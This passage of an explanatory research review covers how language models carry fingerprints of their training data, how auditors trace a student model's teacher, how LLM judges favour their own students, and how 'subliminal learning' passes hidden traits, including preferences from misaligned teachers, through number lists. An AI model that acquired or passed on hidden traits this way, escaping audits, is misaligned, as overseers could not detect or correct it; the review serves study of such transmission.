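The public models were much easier to tell apart than those trained on the same data, which suggests that the differences come mainly from the training data. Some of the most distinctive tokens fit this explanation. For example, "XXXX" was typical of the Japanese model Sarashina2, and web text often uses such strings to mask telephone numbers and e-mail addresses. "Category" was typical of Pythia, and it often appears as a label after the main text of a web page.

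*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Its classifier was trained to distinguish several large collections of web text. Given output from models that were each pretrained on one of these collections, it could often identify the right collection, although it had never trained on text from a model.

The comparison of sizes also bears on transfer between architectures, because Suzuki and colleagues' three models had different widths and the largest had more layers. The neural classifier was still right only 55.6% of the time after training on a million texts from each. Networks with different architectures can therefore learn similar distributions over text from the same data, though their internal workings may still be quite different.

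The order of the training data had a relatively strong effect on word frequencies. Suzuki and colleagues found that word counts separated models that differed only in data order about as well as models that differed in both data order and initial weights. They infer that initial weights do not affect word frequencies, but this seems too strong, since word counts gave 38.0% accuracy when only the initial weights differed.

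Fine-tuning can create a fingerprint in the same way. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained model on the same instructions and answers, changing only the order of the examples. A classifier then identified the right copy 40.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. So a detectable difference between a teacher with a trait and a copy without it doesn't prove that the trait caused the difference, because two training runs without any trait may also differ.

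Suzuki and colleagues think such small differences in word frequency are unlikely to cause practical problems, but they did not test what happens when another model trains on the text.

### Traces of the random initialization

When the models differed only in their initial weights, the classifier beat guessing by 6.6 percentage points. The sampling error in a test of 10,000 texts is about half a point, so this is far more than chance would explain. But the effect is small, and it shrank as Suzuki and colleagues continued training the models to a trillion tokens. Their classifiers used only generated text, so in principle anyone with enough samples could detect this trace.

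A second line of research looks for traces of the initial weights inside the model. It starts from the observation, described earlier, that an untrained transformer already favours certain tokens. Li and colleagues attribute this to the activation function, a simple operation in each layer that treats positive and negative numbers differently. ReLU, for example, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

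Suppose two unrelated inputs are represented by long lists of random numbers that average zero. The lists point in unrelated directions, so their cosine similarity (a measure of how far two directions agree) is close to 0. After ReLU, neither list contains a negative number, and their directions partly agree. If the numbers follow a normal distribution with variance 1, their mean after ReLU is 1/√(2π) and their mean square is 1/2. The expected similarity is the square of the mean divided by the mean square:

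(1/2π) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

Attention, the part of a layer that combines information from preceding tokens, strengthens this effect. In an untrained network, it roughly averages the lists at different positions, which cancels much of what differs between them and keeps what they share. In Li and colleagues' simplified network, one attention step raises the similarity between two texts of T tokens to T/(T + π − 1), or 0.98 for 128 tokens. The increase is smaller in a realistic network. Unrelated inputs to an untrained 12-layer transformer had an average similarity of 0.46.

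Unrelated inputs therefore produce last-layer vectors that point partly in the same direction, which depends on the random weights. The unembedding matrix gives the highest scores to the tokens that best match this direction, so the same few tokens often rank first. The strength of the effect depends on the architecture. Across 10,000 random sequences, the token that most often ranked first did so for 2.6% to 6.8% of sequences in a small GPT-2-style network, and for less than 0.1% in a small Llama-style network.

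Training hides most of this preference without removing it completely. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, compared networks before and after training and found that their token preferences had a correlation of only about 0.006. That was still consistently above the level for unrelated networks. They turned this into a test of whether two models began from the same random weights:

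1. Feed the same random vectors into both models in place of real tokens, and record each model's internal state or its scores for all tokens.
2. In each model, find the outputs with the lowest average values, and keep those that appear on both lists.
3. For each of these outputs, measure how similarly the two models rank the random inputs.
4. Check whether the resulting correlations are higher than those between two tables of random numbers.

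Tong and colleagues applied the test to four small networks they had trained on the same text in the same order, but from different random starting weights. Using internal states, they matched every trained network to its own starting weights, with p-values of 0.003 or less. When they compared trained networks with the starting weights of others, the p-values were between 0.035 and 0.49, above their threshold of 0.01. The test also linked Llama-2-7B to Code Llama, a descendant trained on another 500 billion tokens.

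SeedPrints requires feeding random vectors into a model and reading its internal states, which can't be done with only a passage of text or a chat window. The test shows that a trained network retains something of its initialization, but not that the text it writes contains the same trace.

This difference may explain why the trace persists in tests on random vectors but fades in tests on ordinary text. Pretraining teaches models to make similar predictions on ordinary text, so their writing becomes more alike. It constrains their responses to random vectors much less, so preferences from their starting weights can remain there. A teacher's text would then contain very little information about the teacher's starting weights for a student to learn from. If sharing those weights makes it easier for a trait to pass, the reason is more likely how the student's own network responds to training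 on the text.

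## Does a student inherit its teacher's fingerprint?

A student model trained on a teacher's text picks up much of the teacher's fingerprint, even when the two have different architectures. The student's own writing is often enough to identify the teacher. The fingerprint can survive later training, though fine-tuning on another model's text soon replaces it. But most of what the student picks up is visible in the training text, so this doesn't show that a student can acquire a hidden trait.

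### The training text outweighs the base model

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models from different families, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B, on the same collection of dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They then fine-tuned two copies of a single base model, Qwen2.5-7B, one on answers from Llama's instruct version and the other on Gemma's answers to the same prompts. A classifier could tell these two copies apart 98.9% of the time, almost as often as it had the two teachers (99.9%).

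These results suggest that fine-tuning text can affect a model's fingerprint more than the base model does. The base model still matters a little. An accuracy of 59.8% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.196 between the Llama and Gemma students, so training on the same dialogues did not make them identical.

In the Qwen experiment, the two students started with the same weights and saw the same prompts, so nearly all of the difference between them must come from their teachers' answers. Random variation between training runs is much too small to explain it, since Suzuki and colleagues could barely distinguish copies of a model fine-tuned on the same examples in a different order. But the 98.9% accuracy shows only that the two students differ from each other. Showing that each resembles its own teacher requires comparing the students' text with the teachers'.

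### Tracing a teacher from its student's text

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught You That?* that measuring how similar a student's text is to each candidate teacher's hardly helps to identify the teacher. Their students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned to summarise, answer questions or follow instructions. Each learned from one of five much larger models in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Similarity scores had an average AUC of about 0.52. (AUC is the probability that a method ranks a true match above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Choosing the candidate that assigned the highest probability to the student's text didn't help either. For example, Gemma gave a low probability to film-review summaries by its own student.

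Grammar was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the final answer is" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They took the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' texts and trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher from them. Applied to the students' texts, it named the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier that used sequences of actual words scored 44% to 68%, and did better than the grammatical patterns only on general instructions. (The paper's running text gives somewhat different figures for some datasets, but the same ranking.)

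Later methods are more accurate because they correct for how similar or probable a candidate's text would be in any case. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, do this with an earlier checkpoint of the student, a copy of its weights saved before the distillation. They have each candidate teacher answer a set of prompts and give its answers the score

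score = average of log p_S − average of log p_R

where p_S is the probability that the student gives each token and p_R is the probability that the earlier checkpoint gives it. Text that is easy for any model to predict has a high probability under both, so the subtraction cancels this advantage. What remains is how much more probable the candidate's text has become since the checkpoint.

To test the method, Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, each on about 1,000 mathematical answers from one teacher (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B or GPT-OSS-120B). They kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics, and added a fourth candidate teacher that had taught none of them. The method identified the right teacher for all 19. Without the subtraction, the student's probabilities identified the right teacher for only two. In a separate run, the method identified each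 of the three teachers after a student had trained on just 32 of that teacher's answers.

An outside auditor often has no earlier checkpoint and can't see the student's probabilities. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, therefore developed a method called SCOUT that needs only text:

1. Give the student and all the candidates the same prompts, and count the sequences of three to five parts of speech in each answer.
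2. Average each candidate's counts into a profile, and discard the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates.
3. Measure the distance from each of the student's answers to each profile (one minus their cosine similarity).
4. Correct the average distance for each candidate T as follows, and choose the candidate with the lowest result:

Z(T) = (average distance from the student to T − average distance from the other candidates to T) / σ(T)

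Here σ(T) is the standard deviation of the other candidates' distances to T. A candidate with a generic style is close to all the others, so its closeness to the student is weak evidence that it is the teacher. If the best candidate doesn't beat the second best by a large enough margin, SCOUT doesn't name a teacher.

The ATLAS method, which learns a separate model of each family's text, can also trace teachers. Ko and colleagues trained a version on text from GPT, Claude and Gemini, then applied it to six public models with known teachers, two per family, with each pair built on different base models. It attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to the right family. It attributed both of GPT's students to GPT, although one was built on Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama-3.1-8B.

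The table summarises the main tests:

| Method | What the auditor needs | Students | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech patterns (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Text | GPT-2 on seven datasets | 5 | 51–71% accuracy |
| Earlier checkpoint (Rawat and colleagues) | Text, the student's probabilities, a checkpoint | 19 made for the test | 4 | 19 correct |
| | | 7 public models taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 7 correct |
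| SCOUT (Jang and colleagues) | Text | 19 trained on mathematics | 4 | 18 correct |
| | | 19 trained on conversation | 4 | 15 correct |
| | | 12 descendants of DeepSeek-R1's students | 10 | 12 correct |
| ATLAS (Ko and colleagues) | Text | 6 public models | 3 families | 6 correct |

The rows are not directly comparable, because SCOUT's results for the two groups of 19 come from a harder task, in which the method could decline to answer and had to name the same teacher on two sets of prompts. SCOUT also named no teacher for any of these students when the true one was missing from the list. On a similar task, Rawat and colleagues' method detected the teacher of 13 of its 19 students. It found the teacher of all 12 students of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, which write out their reasoning, but only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't.

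### What the students copy

Thirteen of the 19 mathematics students came from a different model family than their teacher, so a fingerprint can pass between families. In the other six pairs, both models were Llama or both were Qwen. The patterns that identified the teachers are often easy to see. Llama-3.3-70B divides its solutions under headings such as "Step 1", Qwen3-8B often writes "let me" and "Hmm", and GPT-OSS-120B leaves out subjects and articles, as in "Compute product". Jang and colleagues found the same patterns in the students' answers to new problems, whichever base model the student used.

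Jang and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. The three teachers had used different sampling settings, so they regenerated the training answers with the same settings for all three and retrained the students. All 19 students still moved closest to their own teacher. Answer length could not explain the results either, since a method that used only character counts identified every student of GPT-OSS-120B but none of Qwen3-8B's.

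A fingerprint can also consist of unusual characters. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 use many characters outside the basic English set. Rawat and colleagues trained four students on text from o1, then replaced these characters with plain codes in other o1 answers. The replacement made the answers less probable for all four students, relative to an earlier checkpoint, and the effect was larger than in any of nine comparison models.

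### How long the inheritance lasts

Developers often continue to train a student after distillation. The 12 descendants in the table came from two small Qwen models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Different groups then trained them further, in ten cases without any more text from R1. Most of the ten went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers that it writes itself. SCOUT still identified R1 for all 12, both with mathematics prompts and with ordinary conversation. The method that uses an earlier checkpoint also succeeded on mathematics, but it identified R1 for at most four of the 12 with conversation prompts.

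Jang and colleagues then followed 13 series of public checkpoints, each beginning with a model that had not yet been distilled. On both sets of prompts, every later, distilled checkpoint was closer to its teacher, relative to the other candidates, than the first checkpoint was. The same happened with Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. It moved towards both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers were part of its training data.

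The fingerprint is much less durable when the later training uses text from another model. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned 36 students, each on 800 answers from a model other than its original teacher. After 80 answers, SCOUT attributed 29 of the students to the new teacher, and after 200 it attributed all of them. In a second experiment with 18 students and 1,000 new answers, they removed the new teacher from the list of candidates to see if SCOUT could still identify the old one. It did so for all 18 students after 20 answers, but for only six after all 1,000, which is what guessing among the three remaining candidates would give. The old fingerprint may still have been there in a form that SCOUT can't detect.

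### Where tracing fails

Teachers that resemble each other are hard to tell apart. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all seven public students when the list contained ten fairly distinct candidates. When Jang and colleagues added the other six students as candidates, SCOUT chose R1 for only one of the seven. The checkpoint method still chose R1 for six, perhaps because it measures how the student changed instead of only what it resembles now.

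That method also has weaknesses. When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, they could not identify R1 as the teacher of any of its students. The students had learned mostly from the reasoning, since the final answers averaged 225 words on one set of problems and the full text about 3,600. Companies often hide the reasoning of their commercial models. Special instructions can also disguise a teacher. When Llama-3.3-70B had written its answers in a prescribed mathematical format, the method identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. This rose to three when the researchers gave each candidate teacher examples of the student's writing to imitate.

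The choice of reference checkpoint also matters. For a student built on an instruct model, a base model was a poor reference, and the method then failed completely when the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B. Deciding whether any of the candidates is the teacher is harder still. Rawat and colleagues used known cases to set a threshold for this decision. It was correct 83% of the time for new students of familiar teachers, but only 61% for students of new teachers.

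For these reasons, resemblance between two commercial models is only weak evidence of distillation. ATLAS attributed 85.2% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to Claude, but it could choose only between GPT, Claude and Gemini. In Desai and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.2 could name any laboratory, and it attributed most of K2.6's texts to Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 may well write more like Claude than like GPT or Gemini and still have a recognisable style of its own. Resemblance also doesn't show which model learned from the other. Rawat and colleagues found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and that R1 might have learned from o1 or from an earlier version of QwQ. They describe these findings as preliminary, since the candidates may have learned from one another.

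Rawat and colleagues also ask which fingerprint a student inherits when one model writes the training text and another paraphrases it. The student might inherit the fingerprint of either model, or some of both. They did not test this.

### Imitated style and hidden traits

A student can pick up habits from its teacher, such as writing "let me" before each step of a calculation, giving long answers, using headings, taking a formal tone and adding historical background. These habits are behaviours, so in a loose sense the fingerprint already carries behaviour from one architecture to another.

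But all these habits are visible in the training text. Text from Qwen3-8B repeats "let me" often, and hard-label distillation directly raises the probability that a student will produce those tokens in similar contexts. Any network that can learn from the text should learn this habit, whatever its initial weights or architecture. The habit may also appear with new subjects. Rawat and colleagues could still identify the teachers of students trained on mathematics when they gave those students programming prompts. This is ordinary generalisation from visible examples, and someone who had read the training text could have predicted it.

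Subliminal learning is different because a reader could not predict the trait from the training data, as when a student trained on lists of numbers starts to prefer owls. To demonstrate it, an experiment must ask the student questions unrelated to its training data and compare the answers with those of a matched control. The tracing experiments do neither. They compare students of different teachers, which shows that the identity signal passes to the student. Hidden traits may also have passed, but the experiments would not have detected them because they measure only how the students write.

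The distinction is hardest to apply to content. If a teacher flatters users in its dialogues, a student trained on them may become sycophantic by imitation, and no hidden signal is needed to explain it. If a teacher tends to choose cautious examples, a reader might notice only after hundreds of answers. One practical test is to remove the suspected feature from the training text and train a new student. If the behaviour still appears, the feature was not its only carrier.

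### Preference leakage

An inherited style can have practical consequences even if the student has no hidden trait. Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, showed that such a judge tends to favour students trained on its own output. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the base models Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on the answers. The judges then compared pairs of students that had the same base model but different teachers.

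To measure the bias, Li and colleagues compare a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under the two teachers. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, but only 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and 60% exceeds it by 10 points, or 20% of the average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this percentage excess for the two students. It would be zero if both judges gave each student the same win rate.

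| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias is stronger when the judge is more closely related to the model that wrote the training data. With Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score was 23.6% when the judge had written the data, 8.9% when the judge was a closely related model, such as GPT-4 Turbo for data from GPT-4o, and 2.8% when it was an older member of the family, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The bias can also pass through an intermediate model. When a student of the judge wrote the training data for a second student, the score was still about 20%.

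How a student learns from its teacher matters as well. The largest effect came from training directly on the teacher's text, which is also how a fingerprint passes. When the teacher only chose the better of two existing answers and the student trained on these choices, the score was 5.2%. When the researchers put four of the teacher's answers in the student's prompt without changing its weights, the score was −2.7%.

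Preference leakage may occur because judges favour answers written in a familiar manner, even when they can't identify their source. The judges' accuracy at recognising their own students' answers was close to guessing or below it, which could suggest a hidden signal. But a BERT classifier could detect differences between the students' answers, identifying which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

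Li and colleagues tested this by having another model rewrite the students' answers to remove one kind of feature at a time. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, to 9.8% without the formatting and to 11.2% without the wording. For the Llama and Gemini students, the same changes lowered it from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2%, respectively. Visible features therefore account for part of the bias, and for roughly half of it in the GPT-4o and Gemini students. The rest could come from content or from stylistic features that the rewriting missed.

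An inherited fingerprint doesn't always produce this bias. The judges showed almost no favouritism between the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, even though the two students' texts differed. The classifier was right 82.4% of the time over the three students. If it had been unable to tell these two apart, it could have been right at most 67% of the time, assuming equal numbers of answers from each student.

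Even a large leakage score measures only the judge's preferences. It doesn't show that the student shares them, because the students wrote answers but never judged any. Testing whether GPT-4o's preferences had passed to its student would require having the student judge answers and comparing its verdicts with those of a matched control.

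## Why was a shared starting point thought necessary?

Two findings by Cloud and colleagues made shared starting weights look necessary for subliminal learning. In their experiments, number lists carried traits between copies of one model but mostly not between different models. They also proved a theorem that explains the effect when teacher and student start from the same weights. The theorem doesn't cover other pairs of models, so it doesn't rule out transfer between them.

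### The number-list experiment

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1 models and a fine-tuning service that OpenAI no longer offers. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, therefore repeated the animal experiment on open models, using most of the original code. Their version has six steps:

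1. Give a model such as Qwen2.5-7B a standing instruction, for example "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The model with this instruction is the teacher.
2. Show the teacher a few numbers and ask it to continue the list with up to ten more, each between 0 and 999. Collect 30,000 answers.
3. Discard every answer that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
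4. Fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on these lists.
5. Fine-tune a matched control in the same way on lists that the model wrote without the instruction.
6. Ask both fine-tuned copies 50 questions such as "In one word, what is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and compare how often they name the teacher's favourite.

The effect can be very large. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran a similar experiment with a Qwen2.5-7B teacher that favoured cats. The student chose the cat in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for the control.

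Transfer also varies a lot between traits and models. van der Weijden and colleagues found a stronger effect for favourite politicians than for animals. A Qwen control mentioned Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured him did so in about 78%. But when the teacher favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, its Qwen students named that animal less often than the control did. Gemma students showed a smaller effect than Qwen students, and Ministral-8B students showed almost none for any trait, although they had the same starting weights as their teachers. So a shared starting point is not enough to produce noticeable transfer.

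A simple classifier could hardly distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control's, with an AUC of 0.53 where guessing gives 0.5. The trait signal in a single list must be very faint, at least in the features this classifier used, but a student trains on 10,000 lists.

Cloud and colleagues also tested misaligned teachers, and used computer code and written reasoning as training data. Number lists gave the strongest effect, which is one reason most follow-up work uses them. In one test, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's answers, which kept the overall frequencies but destroyed the order and the link to each prompt. Tang and colleagues report that this sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. Much of the signal in that model therefore seems to depend on where each number appears, not only on how often it appears.

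### Failures between different models

Number lists mostly failed to pass on the preference when the student and teacher had different base models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) summarises the original finding as a requirement for a shared starting point that "largely" holds. The exception was a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably came from the same checkpoint. If so, the exception supports the requirement, because the two models shared a starting point.

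These failures counted against the simplest explanation, that the lists contained a hidden reference to the animal. If certain numbers had a meaning that linked them to owls, any capable model trained on the lists should have picked up the link. The failures suggested that the link was specific to one set of weights.

But some students learn poorly from any teacher. Ministral hardly responded even to its own teachers' lists, so if it also failed to pick up a preference from Qwen's, that would be weak evidence that the two models need a common starting point.

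### The argument from shared weights

Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student starts from the weights the teacher had before it acquired the trait, a single small training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives a short derivation that also yields the direction of the step.

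Let Δ be the teacher's displacement, meaning the change in each of its weights as it acquired the trait. Let J be the Jacobian of the outputs on which the student trains. This is a table that lists how much each output changes for a small change in each weight. It depends on the input, and at the start it is the same for both models because they have the same weights. If the displacement is small, then

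teacher's output − student's output ≈ JΔ

Suppose the student trains to reduce half the squared difference between these outputs. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces this loss fastest. With step size η, the first update is

first update ≈ η F Δ, where F = the average of JᵀJ over the training inputs

(Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.) The matrix F keeps the parts of the teacher's displacement that affect the training outputs and suppresses the rest.

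The dot product of the displacement with the update shows whether they point in broadly the same direction. Leaving out the step size, it is

Δ · FΔ = the average of |JΔ|²

An average of squares can't be negative, so the update never points away from the teacher. Equivalently, F has no negative eigenvalues. The dot product is zero only if the teacher's displacement has no effect, to this approximation, on any output in the training data.

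The argument doesn't depend on what the training data is about. The inputs can be number prompts or random noise, as long as the teacher's displacement changes its outputs on them. The argument also holds for language models trained on probabilities, where the formula for F contains an extra matrix that also has no negative eigenvalues. Training on sampled tokens instead gives the same update on average.

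### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights and a single training output, with J = (2, 1). The output rises by 2 when the first weight rises by 1, and by 1 when the second weight does. While acquiring the trait, the teacher's first weight rose by 1 and its second stayed the same, so Δ = (1, 0) and its training output rose by 2. The direction of the student's update is

JᵀJΔ = (2, 1) × 2 = (4, 2)

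With a step size of 0.1, the student's first weight rises by 0.4 and its second by 0.2. If the trait's strength equals the first weight, the trait rises by 0.4 in the student, compared with 1 in the teacher. The student's second weight also rises, although the teacher's did not change, because raising either weight brings the student's output closer to the teacher's.

In a student with different wiring, the strength of the trait equals minus the second weight, so the same update lowers the trait by 0.2. In another student, the trait equals the second weight, so the update raises it by 0.2. The training output rises by 1 in all three students, which is halfway to the teacher's output, so nobody could tell from the training loss which of them had acquired the trait.

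The same reasoning applies to real networks. An unrelated student has its own Jacobian, and its outputs differ from the teacher's even before the teacher acquires a trait. If the two networks produce the same kinds of output, the student's first update has two parts:

- **From the trait signal:** η × the average of J_Sᵀ J_T Δ, where J_S and J_T are the Jacobians of the student and of the teacher's base model.
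- **From the identity signal:** η × the average of J_Sᵀ × (output of the teacher's base model − output of the student).

When the two models start from the same weights, the second part is zero and the first reduces to FΔ. When they start from different weights, the first part contains two different Jacobians, so it is no longer an average of squares and its direction is not guaranteed. If the architectures also differ, the weights don't correspond, and "towards the teacher" has no clear meaning. The second part would be the same if the teacher had no trait, so a matched control receives it too, and comparing with that control isolates the effect of the trait.

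### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't determine how far the student moves. It holds even if the student's update points only very slightly towards the teacher, or at a right angle to that direction, so a model like Ministral can show no visible effect without contradicting it.

A student can also move towards the teacher's weights without acquiring the trait. If the teacher acquired the trait in one small training step, its weights moved in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest. The student's first step then strengthens the trait too, or leaves it unchanged. But a real teacher takes many steps, and the total change in its weights can point in a rather different direction. The student also takes many steps, and the theorem covers only the first.

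The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the number-list experiment described above, because the teacher there has an instruction in its prompt and unchanged weights, so Δ is zero. Cloud and colleagues also obtained transfer from teachers they had fine-tuned to have the preference, as *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* notes. These teachers are closer to what the theorem describes.

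### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier, where researchers can measure the quantities in the theorem. The classifier recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) uses a version with two hidden layers of 256 units, ten outputs for the digits, and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning.

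The teacher trains on digit images using only the ten digit outputs. Its auxiliary outputs change anyway, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains only to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of pure noise. Over 100 repetitions, the students classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.3%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%, so the starting weights and the noise make a large difference.

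Li and colleagues used a similar network to find out which parts of it matter:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Same starting weights, only the hidden part trains | 73.1% |
| Same starting weights, only the auxiliary output layer trains | 8.4% |
| No training | 8.4% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |

Transfer therefore happens through the hidden part of the network, which the digit outputs and the auxiliary outputs share. It disappears when the student starts from different weights, as the early results on language models would suggest.

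Kitkana and Arora tested whether the theorem's explanation still holds after the first step. At each step, they compared the direction that best matches the auxiliary outputs with the direction that best improves digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles. They then removed the part of each update that improved digit recognition. The students matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before, but their accuracy fell to 10.1%, so the slight but persistent agreement was responsible for nearly all of the transfer.

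Li and colleagues explain why such a weak agreement can have a large effect. They split the student's update into three parts. The first has the same form as in the theorem and never opposes the teacher's training. The other two come from changes in the weights and from the teacher's other training images. These two can be much larger on any given step, but they behave like noise and tend to cancel out, while the first part accumulates. The explanation assumes that the Jacobians change slowly during training, which is more realistic for very large networks than for small ones.

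A defence that only weakens the agreement may therefore do little. Kitkana and Arora tried liminal training, which penalises departures from the original model's outputs and gradually removes the penalty. This reduced the agreement early in training, but the students still reached 49.0%.

### Predicting transfer before training

Madl turned the theorem's yes-or-no condition into a measurement called "coverage", which can be computed before the student trains. Coverage is the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's displacement. It measures how much of the update points towards the teacher, regardless of the update's size.

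Madl trained digit students on 54 kinds of noise images, which differed in properties such as brightness and level of fine detail. The rank correlation between coverage and the students' final accuracy was about 0.95. Larger first updates went with slightly lower accuracy (−0.36). How closely a student finally matched the auxiliary outputs was almost unrelated to its accuracy on digits (−0.13), as the two-weight example would suggest.

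Correlations in results already seen can be misleading, so Madl also made predictions for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them. The predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Madl had expected little transfer from one kind, which contained only fine detail, because digits are mostly smooth shapes. The prediction based on coverage was 81.5% accuracy, and the actual accuracy was 82.5%. In another test, Madl mixed two kinds of noise in different proportions. As coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042, accuracy rose from 12% to 54%.

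The method also predicted that transfer would fail between networks with different starting weights. The update from one network's teacher did not overlap positively with the displacement of a teacher that started from different weights, and the students of such teachers stayed at chance. When teacher and student shared starting weights, the student could even inherit the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher had learned the wrong label for each digit, its student tended to give the same wrong labels.

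These results are strong evidence for the shared-weights explanation in small networks, but the approximation behind them gets worse as the teacher trains for longer. The cosine between the student's actual first update and FΔ fell from 0.98 for teachers trained for one pass through the data to 0.87 for those trained for ten. Madl also notes that the digit experiment differs from ordinary distillation because the shared weights are random and the auxiliary outputs are separate from the outputs that express the trait. In pretrained language models, where neither is true, Madl found that coverage did not reliably predict whether a preference for a single word would pass to the student.

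### Which weights have to match?

A student with different starting weights differs from its teacher everywhere at once, so its failure doesn't show which differences matter. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, therefore gave digit students new random weights in one part of the network at a time:

| Part of the student with new random weights | Effect on transfer |
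|---|---|
| None | Accuracy approaches the teacher's with enough auxiliary outputs |
| One or both hidden layers | Weaker, but recovers with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary output layer | Much weaker |
| Digit output layer | Accuracy stays at chance |

The teacher and student needed matching weights only in their two output layers; their hidden layers, which contain most of the weights, could differ. The auxiliary output layer converts the network's internal state into the auxiliary outputs. If teacher and student share this layer, a student that matches the outputs on enough noise images must develop an internal state similar to the teacher's, even if its hidden layers compute that state differently. The digit output layer then converts this state into a digit. The student's digit output layer is not trained, so it gives the right digit only if it started close to the teacher's.

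Sharing only the output layers was enough for transfer even between different architectures. Students with one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher still classified digits better than chance, and so did a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns. The convolutional student needed noise with smooth patches, because noise that varied independently at each pixel did not reliably activate it. According to Brockers and colleagues, the original work had achieved transfer to another architecture only by first distilling the student on the teacher.

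These findings help explain a disagreement in the literature. Li and colleagues call shared initialization a strict prerequisite because their student with different starting weights performed no better than chance. But giving a whole network different starting weights also changes its digit output layer, and in Brockers and colleagues' experiments, changing that layer alone prevented transfer. If Li and colleagues changed every layer, as their description suggests, their result doesn't show that the hidden layers must match.

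Transfer can also fail when the output layers match. Brockers and colleagues found that a student with too few units could not reproduce the teacher's internal state, while one with too many fitted the noise images it had seen and did not generalise. Accuracy levelled off at about 29% with only 1,000 noise images per pass, however many auxiliary outputs there were, but peaked at about 83% with millions of images and just one auxiliary output. Tasks with more categories were harder to transfer, even when the teacher performed them well.

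Even a completely shared starting point did not always let the student learn the teacher's ability. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, the teacher still classified digits accurately. The student's accuracy collapsed, mainly because its auxiliary output layer drifted away from the teacher's during training. Keeping that layer fixed made the decline much slower. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only the direction of one small step, while training takes thousands.

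It is unclear how well these results carry over to language models. A language model uses the same unembedding matrix to score both numbers and animal names, so it has no separate output layers to keep or replace. A digit output layer with new random weights has no connection to digits before training, whereas every pretrained language model has already learned from text when to produce the word "owl". Two pretrained models may therefore have compatible outputs even though they began from different random weights, in which case the most complete failure in the digit experiments would not necessarily occur.

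The theorem gives a sufficient condition. If the teacher and student start from the same weights and the steps are small, training on the teacher's outputs will not move the student away from the teacher. A shared start would be necessary only if J_Sᵀ J_T Δ never strengthened the trait in an unrelated student, and the example with two weights shows that it can. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does so consistently in real language models, and later ones have found some transfer between models with different initializations.

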